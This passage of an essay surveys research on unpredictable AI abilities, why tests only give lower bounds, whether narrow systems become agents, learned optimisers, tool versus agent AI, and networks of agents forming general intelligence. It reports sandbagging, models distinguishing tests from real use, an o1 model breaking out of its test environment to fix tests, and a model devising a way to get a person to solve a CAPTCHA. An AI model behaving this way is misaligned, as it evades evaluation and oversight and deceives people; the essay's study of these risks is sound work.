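Even so, performance on these four tests rose gradually after the threshold. A developer who knew the threshold could watch for it. But the figure of 2.2 applies only to that training data and set-up. Developers would have to find the threshold for each new ability, usually after some model had already passed it.

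Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they split into two groups, one that usually succeeded and one that usually failed. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

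The proportion of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. But someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump, a steady rise or even a temporary decline, depending on the random seeds. On this account, individual models do either learn the skill or fail to, but the probability of learning it changes smoothly with size.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, replaced part of each copy's last layers with random numbers, and retrained the copies on news articles and exam questions. Some copies scored near zero on the exam, while others did at least as well as random guessing. All copies of a model three times larger did at least that well. The skill was mainly answering in the required format, so this is weak evidence about more impressive abilities.

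The result still matters for companies that train very large models, because they can rarely afford to train one twice. If a medium-sized model lacks a dangerous skill, that may be due to chance, and another model of the same size might have learned it.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when an ability appears during training. They used Pythia, a set of small language models whose developers had saved copies throughout training, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence it had already seen once. All the models at the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. The point in training at which models learned it varied randomly from seed to seed, although larger models learned it earlier on average.

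Within a single training run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of training, the copies were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of the run. The cause was a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it uses. When the researchers applied the attention patterns from just after the jump to the copy from just before it, they recovered most of the ability.

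A model can therefore be one small internal change away from an ability that barely shows in its answers. However, continuing a repeated sequence is a very simple skill, and the largest of these models was over 400 times smaller than GPT-3. Nobody has shown that an ability as complicated as planning a research project can appear this way.

### Predicting an ability in advance

Average performance is easier to predict than performance on a particular task. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found a predictable relationship between a model's loss and its average error across many tests, but left predicting error on individual tests to future work.

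In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined each of the 46 tests in the same data separately. Only 18, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the rest, performance fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict, or showed no trend. Details of the set-up could also change the pattern. On a test of common-sense questions, scores went up and down in one study but improved smoothly in another that used the same training text and differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues allow that better techniques may eventually make these predictions reliable.

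Snell and colleagues developed a method for tasks that every existing model still fails. They fine-tune a weak model on examples of the task, which makes the ability appear at a higher loss, and so in a less capable model, than it would without fine-tuning. The more examples they use, the earlier it appears. They describe this with the formula

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are constants that they estimate from the results. They then use the formula to predict E for a model that sees only the few examples in a prompt.

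They tried this on four tests where larger models had already succeeded, so they could check their predictions. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value each time. In some cases, they could make the prediction using only models trained with a quarter of the computing power at which the ability appeared.

That warning is useful but short. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that the computing power used to train the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about ten months. Better training methods could shorten that time.

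The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, takes a middle position in the dispute. Bengio and colleagues say that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. They report that researchers disagree about how unpredictably these abilities emerge, and that it is too early to say whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

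### Why a test gives only a lower bound

If developers can't reliably predict an ability, they have to find it by testing. They run a model on benchmarks with known answers and on tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. They also use red teams, people who try to make the model do something harmful or find weaknesses that standard tests miss. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models. Many of these companies promise extra precautions if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability.

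A model that passes a fair test can do the task, but one that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, different tools or more time. The result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-known example. An OpenAI model solved 17.7% of a set of arithmetic word problems called MultiArith. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" before the answer, it solved 78.7%. The model's parameters were the same in both cases. The added sentence led the model to write out intermediate steps, which it could then use to reach the answer.

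Other researchers had already improved models' reasoning by showing them worked solutions, so the surprise was how little help the model needed. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used a program to search for a better sentence and raised the score from 78.7% to 82.0%. Kojima and colleagues reached 93.0% by including eight worked examples in the prompt. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have missed most of what the model could do.

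The same sentence also raised scores on other tasks, from 31% to 52% for tracking objects that people swap and from almost zero to 58% for joining the last letters of four words. It didn't help with common-sense questions, where the score fell slightly on one test.

Repeated attempts can raise scores further. Google's PaLM solved 12.5% of the school mathematics problems in a set called GSM8K when it had to answer directly. It solved 43.0% with the step-by-step sentence, and 70.1% when the researchers also had it try each problem many times and took the most common answer. These changes in how people used the finished model raised its score more than fivefold. This figure comes from one model and one kind of problem, so it is not a general estimate of how much ability can go undetected in a model.

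Developers now train models to reason in steps, so that sentence is much less of a secret. But newer techniques have the same effect. Bengio and colleagues note that a reasoning model's abilities can grow after its initial development as people give it more computing power. Tools and memory matter too, as the large difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows. A company can test a model before release only with the techniques available then, but its customers may use it with techniques developed over the following year.

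Models may also do worse in a test than they could, which would make even a well-designed test misleading. Researchers call this behavior "sandbagging" and have observed it in experiments. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could allow dangerous abilities to go undetected.

Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. A model may have memorised the questions from its training data, or may do well on tidy exercises and poorly on real work. This is a serious problem for anyone buying a model, but it causes false alarms rather than leaving abilities undetected.

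### Recent surprises

The clearest recent surprise is Claude Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software, which Anthropic discovered before any general release. The case shows that developers can catch an unplanned ability in time, although it helped that AI companies routinely test for the danger of cyberattacks.

Biology provides a less reassuring example. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models could do so either, so the companies took precautions without knowing whether the models had the ability.

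Both examples involve dangers that specialists had been discussing for years. Bengio and colleagues warn that testing before release can't reveal every way a model might fail, because people use general models for so many things. An ability that standard tests don't cover could go unnoticed until a user happened to need it.

### How large a jump could go unnoticed?

The evidence is consistent with a model going from seeming unable to do a task, or a group of related tasks, to doing it well without its developers noticing at first. This can happen between one model and the next, or after training, when someone finds a better way to use the model. In the second case, the surprise can cover a wider range of tasks, since step-by-step prompting improved arithmetic, letter puzzles and object tracking all at once.

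None of these studies found a sudden jump across nearly all tasks. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, scores on most tests improved steadily while a few stayed at chance. A model that suddenly became better at almost everything would raise the average scores that large AI companies follow closely. Even the biggest hidden gains of 2022 only made models fairly good at school mathematics. An unnoticed leap from the ordinary human level to far beyond it in almost every field would be vastly larger than anything researchers have observed.

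Even if abilities improve smoothly, developers can be surprised when they scale up in large steps. A company that trains its next model with a hundred times more computing power skips the intermediate models in which it could have seen a new ability developing. It can reduce this risk by testing saved copies of the model during training, as Baherwani and colleagues did, but someone still has to choose the tests and look at the results.

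Developers are least likely to notice a new ability when they think they are building something narrow. OpenAI or Google would notice a broad improvement because they run hundreds of general tests and hope for better scores. A company that trains a model on hospital records might never test it on programming.

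## Can a specialised program turn into a general agent?

Besides acquiring abilities that nobody tests for, a specialised program might begin to pursue goals outside its job. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* quotes Nick Bostrom's warning in *Superintelligence* (2014) that purposive behaviour could emerge "spontaneously and haphazardly" from powerful search processes, which are programs that try out many candidates and keep the ones that best meet some criterion. The warning covers programs that search for a solution to a user's problem and programs that search for the best way to organise their own work. Bostrom suggests that it may be better to create agents on purpose.

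### A search that found a radio

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an experiment in which a search produced something its designer had not expected. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell supplied only ten transistors and a board of switches that could connect them in any combination. A computer set the switches to one wiring after another, scored the measured output of each physical circuit, and combined high-scoring wirings to make a new generation.

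Transistor networks almost never oscillate by chance, so at first there was nothing to reward. Layzell got the process started by also giving points for a strong signal, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs then produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and these waves happened to stay stable for the two milliseconds each measurement took. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

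The radio scored well in the search without producing the required oscillation. Its signal was weak and its frequency fluctuated. *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (Krakovna, 2015) uses the radio as an example of narrow AI with unintended results, but describes it as producing that oscillation. Some of the real oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell conclude that such a search may exploit any physical property that affects the circuit, including ones the experimenter never considered.

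The experiment supports only one step of Bostrom's reasoning, that a search can return a different kind of thing from what its user had in mind. The radio was not an agent, and it had no use outside that laboratory. But if the candidates were computer programs instead of circuits, and a program that makes plans scored better than one that doesn't, the search might return a planner even if its user had never thought of building one.

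### The argument that it cannot happen

Jebari and Lundborg accept that a machine could be a general agent but deny that a specialised machine could become one by improving itself. Their argument has five steps.

1. An agent needs both beliefs and desires in order to act.
2. It can acquire new beliefs by learning about the world.
3. It can derive new desires only from desires it already has, unless something outside it intervenes.
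4. A desire that concerns one domain cannot produce a desire that reaches beyond that domain.
5. A specialised agent therefore stays specialised, however intelligent it becomes.

They compare beliefs to a map and desires to destinations. A better map makes it easier to reach a destination but cannot supply one. Observation can also correct a belief in a way that it cannot correct a desire. Someone who believes it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but nothing they see there can show that a wish for rain is mistaken.

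The fourth step relies on what they call productivity, the extent to which a desire can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive. When the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, it forms a new desire to eat the salad, and elsewhere the same hunger would lead it to do something else. AlphaZero's desire to reach a winning position on a digital chessboard is much less productive. It can lead to a desire to advance a particular pawn, but that desire is even narrower. If AlphaZero had the more productive desire to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

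A goal's subject matter is a poor guide to its productivity. An agent with the narrow-sounding desire to maximise the number of paper clips could end up doing almost anything, because almost anything in the world could help or hinder paper-clip production. Iron Ore AI, the pig-iron machine that plans to remove human settlements, has this type of desire from the beginning. Because its beliefs widen but its goals do not, Jebari and Lundborg class it as accidental emergence, which they consider unlikely but explicitly do not try to rule out.

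Jebari and Lundborg also discuss an objection from Linda Linsefors about machines that work in the physical world. A robot lawn mower might learn that fallen sticks get in its way, and then form a desire to remove the tree that drops them. They reply that people read too much into such machines. What a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has is closer to an instruction to turn at a random angle after bumping into something than to a desire for a clean room. That instruction would never lead it to lock the dog out of the kitchen, however much it learned about dust.

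Natural selection is a harder case for them, because it produced general agents from very specialised organisms. They reply that selection acted on those organisms from outside, like a programmer, and accept that a similar process could make an AI more general without human involvement. They don't expect this to happen, because evolutionary methods are slow and inefficient unless researchers guide them.

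### Do the premises hold?

The premise that action needs beliefs and desires is standard, but Jebari and Lundborg interpret it loosely, attributing a desire to any system whose behaviour this helps to predict. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, a forum post, objects that even a rock could then have the goal of behaving like a rock, and would be superintelligent at it. The post favours explaining a robot vacuum cleaner by its design, without attributing any goals to it. This dispute is mostly about words, but it affects the rest of the argument. If desires are only a useful way of predicting what a system does, then any change that makes a different prediction more useful has changed the system's desires.

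The premise that learning adds beliefs is true but incomplete. Training a neural network adjusts a single set of parameters, which determine both what the network represents and how it acts on those representations, so its beliefs and desires aren't stored separately. Jebari and Lundborg themselves say that a neurosurgeon or a chipmaker might see little difference between an agent's beliefs and its desires. A training process that works at the chipmaker's level has no obvious way to change one without changing the other.

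The most doubtful premise is that desires come only from earlier desires. The forum post raises the question of where an AI's first desire would come from. A network that will play the video game *StarCraft* starts with random parameters and wants nothing. The training program changes those parameters until the network tries to win. The network did not reason its way to this desire from an earlier one.

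Jebari and Lundborg could reply that training is an outside influence, which their premise allows. The argument then depends on whether the training program is part of the agent. If it is not, their conclusion holds but offers little reassurance, because nearly every modern AI system is trained, and training can give a system desires it could not have derived for itself. If the training program is part of the agent, the agent can acquire new desires in the way they say is impossible. The forum post concludes for this reason that the line between spontaneous and accidental emergence is arbitrary. Even AlphaZero, their main example, improved at chess entirely through training.

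The premise that a narrow desire cannot produce a wider one is close to true by definition, because whenever a machine with an apparently narrow goal starts to act widely, Jebari and Lundborg can say that its desire was productive all along. A commenter on the forum post makes this complaint, asks how anyone could tell in advance whether a given system is like AlphaZero or like Iron Ore AI, and suggests that the paper's only answer is to run the system and see.

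The physicist Max Tegmark described a computer that earns points when its character saves sheep in a maze. The computer learns to avoid a wolf, which Tegmark describes as acquiring a desire to stay alive. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it has only learned a high-scoring sequence of moves and would not avoid a different predator. They may well be right, but they report no test of this. Testing it would require putting a new predator in the maze, because the score alone is compatible with both descriptions.

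Their conclusion about AlphaZero is still correct, but for a simpler reason than the one they give. AlphaZero takes in only board positions, outputs only moves and estimates of who will win, and encounters nothing else in training. These limits keep it specialised whichever theory of desire is correct.

Language models do not have those limits. Jebari and Lundborg published their paper in October 2020, a few months after GPT-3 appeared, but did not discuss such models. By their criteria, predicting the next word is an unproductive desire because it concerns only text. But much of that text records people pursuing goals, and the same comment on the forum post suggests that GPT-3 might learn agency in order to predict what agents write. A user can then supply a goal by typing a sentence. Jebari and Lundborg could count the user as an outside influence and keep their conclusion, but it would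 take very little to turn a specialised predictor into a general agent.

### Goals that the score leaves open

If training can give a system goals, those goals may still not match the score used in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why. The paper distinguishes what a system has been optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for, if it optimises for anything. People design bottle caps to keep water in bottles, but a bottle cap pursues no goal. A planning program does, because it searches through possible plans for those that score highest on an objective inside the program.

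Training might produce a neural network that runs a search of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues call it a "mesa-optimizer", and "learned optimiser" is a plainer name. Its objective is whichever one happened to perform well in training, not one the programmers wrote. In their example, a program learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and both would earn a perfect score. The difference becomes visible only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. If the program learned to look for red things, it might navigate skilfully to the red object instead of the door.

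Hubinger and colleagues use biological evolution as their main analogy. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people pursue many other things, and some decide not to have children. Plants mostly follow fixed responses shaped by selection and do not search for plans. Hubinger and colleagues ask what makes training produce a system that searches for plans, as people do, or one that follows fixed responses, as plants mostly do.

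One of several factors they consider is the variety of situations the system must handle, and they illustrate its effect with a simple model. Training can spend a total effort *P*, which they measure in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. It must prepare the system for *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. It can spend some of its effort, f(*x*), on building a system that does an amount *x* of searching for itself whenever it meets a situation. It spends the rest on ready-made rules and has to divide that effort among all *N* situations. The total effort that applies to each situation is therefore

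(*P* − f(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

and training will favour the value of *x* that makes this largest. Suppose for illustration that *P* is 100 and f(*x*) is *x*².

| Kinds of situation | Effort per situation from ready-made rules | Effort per situation from the system's own search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.75 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 |

It is best to learn the right responses and hardly search at all when there is one kind of situation, but to put everything into search when there are 20. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable assumptions, and the numbers here depend on an arbitrary choice of f. But the tendency is plausible, and it supports Jebari and Lundborg in one respect, since a system that only ever meets one kind of situation has little need to become a planner. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest keeping tasks restricted, for example by building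 many specialised AI services.

They also argue that restriction might fail because training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method can be simpler than a specific one. For example, a list of every turn in a very long maze is longer than a short program that can solve any maze. A training process that strongly favours short programs could therefore produce a general maze-solver from a single maze. Of these arguments, this one comes closest to showing how a specialised task could produce a more general system, although the result still only solves mazes. Favouring fast programs would have the opposite effect, because searching for a route takes time.

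All of this was theoretical in 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues believed that no existing system contained a dangerous learned optimiser and said that the conditions for producing one were very poorly understood. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) is similarly cautious about the possibility. It is concerned with systems that combine advanced abilities with agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people and the environment. AlphaZero plans in this sense, but the related system AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board.

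Carlsmith describes, under the heading "Byproducts of sophistication", how both properties might appear without anyone aiming for them. If planning is a very useful way to think, strong enough training on another task, such as predicting text, might produce it even if the designers don't expect it, and they might be unable to tell that it had happened. A capable system might also gain strategic knowledge by inferring important facts from information that looked harmless to the people who supplied it. Carlsmith adds that training a system on large amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep the system ignorant of its own situation.

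He also warns against inferring too much from performance. People have often predicted that a machine will need an ability because humans use it for the same task, and he thinks these predictions have a poor record. For instance, he considers it an open question whether DeepMind's AlphaStar plans far ahead, though one might have expected any program that plays *StarCraft* well to do so. Researchers need to look inside the system to settle such a question.

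### Planning that nobody programmed

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* for a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The program learned by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. Unlike AlphaZero, it had no built-in search and no built-in model of what its moves would do, but it could do three rounds of internal calculation before each move.

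The researchers trained probes on the program's internal numbers. For each square of the grid, the probes predicted whether the program would later step onto it, and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it, and which way. They were far more accurate than similar probes trained only on the puzzle. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, they formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the program sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked.

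These patterns might have been a side effect, so Bush and colleagues tried changing them. They built 200 puzzles where the program could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and altered its internal numbers to represent the long one. When they did this in the last of its three layers, the program took the long path and solved the puzzle 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% after random changes of a similar size. In another 200 puzzles, they used the same method to try to make it push a box along a longer route. This worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes.

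When the researchers forced the program to stand still for five moves at the start, its internal plan kept improving while it waited. Across copies saved during training, the ability to solve more puzzles after such a pause developed along with the internal plans.

This is good evidence that training can produce a planner without anyone programming a planning method, as Hubinger and colleagues had suggested. It is not evidence that planning widens a system's goals, since every plan the researchers found concerned walking and pushing boxes, and the program remained as specialised as before. Researchers also use Sokoban specifically to study planning, so the result is less surprising than it would be in a program for sorting photographs. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man too, but they say nobody yet knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic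 environment.

Evidence from language models is closer to what Carlsmith describes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line is about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model's second line compares his hunger to a starving rabbit. The researchers found internal patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model, although it produces one word at a time, considers possible rhymes in advance instead of looking for one only when it needs it.

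When researchers suppressed the model's pattern for "rabbit", it ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted the patterns for "rabbit" and "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. The model therefore chose the last word first and then wrote a line that led to it, even though it outputs only one word at a time.

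The plan was only a line of verse long, and nothing suggests that the model had any goal after finishing the line. The researchers found such patterns in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their tools missed some plans. They report that their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished commercial product, so the experiment cannot show that learning to predict text was enough to produce the planning.

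Both experiments are evidence that a system can plan even if nobody built it to. Neither comes close to showing a specialised program turning into a general agent, and nobody has reported such a case.

### Do tools become agents?

Carlsmith considers the usefulness of agents a stronger reason to expect them than the chance that they arise as a byproduct. Many tasks that people want done, such as running a business or a series of experiments, involve choosing actions for their likely results. He writes that he would find it very comforting to learn that agents had no special advantage at such tasks. Other writers had already argued for years about whether agents have such an advantage.

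In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AI, for assuming that a general AI would be an agent. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that he thought it could be a tool, like Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. As he describes it, both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains the calculation to the user. Programmers can nearly always separate these steps, so they can leave out the step that carries out the action.

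Karnofsky anticipated several objections. One was that a tool might take dangerous actions to collect more data. He replied that it could treat its existing data as fixed and recommend what else to collect. Some people expected that only an agent could improve itself, but he thought a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. Others told him that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He answered that stopping them would require security measures, and that such people would be unlikely to use the institute's safety theories.

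Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he calls such systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and Karnofsky had tried to distinguish tools from oracles. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a planning tool should recommend the best use of its owner's resources. The most valuable of these may be the tool itself, so its best plan might be for the owner to let it act directly. It could reach this conclusion without any desire for freedom. But the owner could still refuse, so the argument explains why an owner might be tempted to let the tool act more than how the tool could escape control.

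Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives a longer reply with two main parts. The first is economic. If human approval takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. The person may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, players mainly chose between the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

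In the second part, on intelligence, Branwen argues that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up. He also gives a short proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only report its answer, so it can match any tool and will sometimes beat it. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also doesn't show how large the advantage is, and an agent that is slightly better but might do something disastrous could be not worth the risk.

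Language models have proved both men partly right. They acquire most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, without acting on the world, and can be used much as Karnofsky imagined. But by connecting a model to a web browser or a command line, programmers can easily put back the step he wanted them to leave out. Branwen says he considered hidden planning inside tools a mostly theoretical danger until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents.

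Companies now build and sell general agents deliberately. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains that users want them and they make business sense. A developer who wants one can start with a model that is already general instead of waiting for a specialised program to become an agent. This makes spontaneous emergence an unlikely origin for the first superintelligence, though Jebari and Lundborg have not proved it impossible. Developers who build an agent deliberately still may not know what it will do. The same page describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and how another OpenAI model thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

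## Can many limited systems add up to a superintelligence that nobody built?

If many limited programs could together do the work of a general agent, no single program would have to become one. Vinge thought a computer network might "wake up" but did not explain how. Later writers describe a more ordinary process in which companies build specialised systems for their customers, and these systems gradually come to rely on one another.

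### Superintelligence as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford University, Drexler (2019) starts from the tasks AI systems perform for people, rather than from the usual picture of a superintelligence as a mind with goals of its own. He calls each kind of task, such as translation or circuit design, a service. As developers automate more tasks, the services together cover more of what people can do. Eventually they include developing new services, so a user with an unfamiliar problem could have a system made for it. Drexler calls the resulting collection Comprehensive AI Services. It would be superintelligent as a whole, but it would not need to contain a general agent.

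A service can be very capable and still limited to one kind of task. A superhuman translation system would have extensive knowledge of medicine, law and humour, but would use it only to translate. Drexler also argues that a collection of services is not the same as a single agent. A translator, a route planner and a circuit designer can each do their job as well as possible without sharing any overall goal. He is less certain that this will always hold, and says the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study.

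People would still guide the development of services in this model, so the individual steps would be deliberate. But nobody would have to decide to build a superintelligence, because one could result from thousands of separate decisions to automate something.

Critics reply that competition favours integrated agents. A company that uses separate services has to choose them, connect them and check what passes between them. A rival with one capable agent avoids this work. As Branwen argued about tools, the rival also saves time if its agent doesn't wait for human approval.

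Drexler answers that general agents offer no compelling value, because anything a customer wants from one is a service that more specialised systems could provide. He accepts that people will hand over tactical decisions that must be made quickly, such as financial trades. But he sees little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because they are slow enough for leaders to take an AI's advice and still make the choice themselves. Since 2019, companies have put much of their effort into general models and agents, which supports the critics. However, a general agent can also delegate tasks to specialised ones, so its success doesn't rule out a network.

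### How a patchwork could form

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (December 2025), argues that general AI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that has general ability although none of its members does. The paper defines AGI as AI that can perform any task that people can routinely perform, which is a stricter standard than the median-person one that Genewein and colleagues use.

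The process starts with agents that have complementary skills. Agents differ in the tools they can use and in their scaffolding, the software that controls the steps a model follows. Scaffolding designed for one kind of work can make an agent worse at others. Businesses also encourage specialisation when they choose a cheap model that is good enough over the best one available, as they often do.

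The agents then delegate work to one another. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, Agent A receives a request for a financial report and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A combines everything into a summary. Together, the four agents can produce a financial analysis that none of them could have produced alone.

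Agents from different companies can work this way only if they can find each other and exchange requests in a common format. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol are two standards for this. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may contribute as much to general ability as improvements in the agents themselves.

The network's growth rate depends on the cost of connecting and using agents. If that cost stays high, companies will connect few agents, and general ability will arrive later, if at all. If standards reduce it to almost nothing, the network could grow faster than anyone can develop safeguards for it. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with electricity and information technology, which at first lowered measured productivity while firms reorganised, and later raised it a great deal.

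The network's abilities might grow gradually as agents join, or they might jump if someone introduces a better orchestrator, the agent that divides up a task and assigns the parts. The new orchestrator would use the same agents more effectively, much as a better prompt can bring out an ability that a single model already had. Tomašev and colleagues add that a patchwork might not need a central orchestrator, since agents could borrow or buy skills from each other directly.

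Some of the parts could be people, such as a technician the network pays to repair a pump or an expert it pays to answer one narrow question. Tomašev and colleagues admit that including people could make the idea trivial, because people already have general intelligence, but they would still count the network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense as long as the AI agents set the objectives and did the coordinating.

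The hypothesis is partly out of date. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours, and no single model came close to having all the abilities they wanted. The best single models have since improved so much that the first general AI may not be a patchwork of limited systems. A network could still matter in going from general AI to superintelligence.

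### Why nobody might notice

A company can test a powerful model before releasing it, but a patchwork of agents has no single developer or release date. Standard tests also examine one system at a time, so each agent could pass its own safety tests while the network gained abilities that nobody had tested. Tomašev and colleagues therefore warn that people might not immediately recognise a patchwork AGI.

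Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of the members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete, and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They could also map which agents communicate. If the same agents keep exchanging large amounts of information, they may have formed what the researchers call a persistent "intelligence core".

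These are sensible signs, but detecting them requires data from across the network. The company that runs one agent sees only that agent's messages, and many of the messages would be commercial secrets. Showing that no member could do a task alone would also take a lot of testing, because a test gives only a lower bound on what an agent can do.

### The collective route to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues instead start with agents that are already generally intelligent. Large numbers of them might form "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, with goals and beliefs that differ from those of their members. People might design these groups, or the groups might emerge from a market in AI services. The agents might also remain separate and coordinate through prices and auctions, so that the economy as a whole solves problems no participant understands.

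Collectives of AI agents would have advantages over human organisations. A human chief executive can't talk to 50,000 employees, so information passes through layers of managers and loses detail. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to all 50,000. If the agents were copies of one model, they might also have fewer conflicting aims. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a collective could become superintelligent even if some barrier kept every individual system at about the human level.

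But they don't know whether copies of one model would make a good team. They attribute the intelligence of human groups mainly to parallel work, which overcomes the limits on what one person can do, and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. Today's AI collectives gain mostly from parallel work. Their specialisation is often superficial, since the "lawyer" and the "accountant" may be the same model with different instructions. Copies of one model can read many documents at once, but they may all misread a sentence in the same way.

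### Experiments on agent teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work alone and a program joins their answers. A centralised team has an orchestrator, the members of a decentralised team discuss the task with each other, and a hybrid team combines the two. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and computing budget, so that a team could not do better just by using more resources.

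| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Relative change, best team | Relative change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
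| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis splits easily into parts. One agent can study regulation while another reads company filings, as in the example from Tomašev and colleagues. A single agent with all the tools still completed about a third of the financial analysis tasks, so the team of agents improved an existing ability more than it created a new one.

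In *Minecraft*, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used computing power that the agents needed for thinking.

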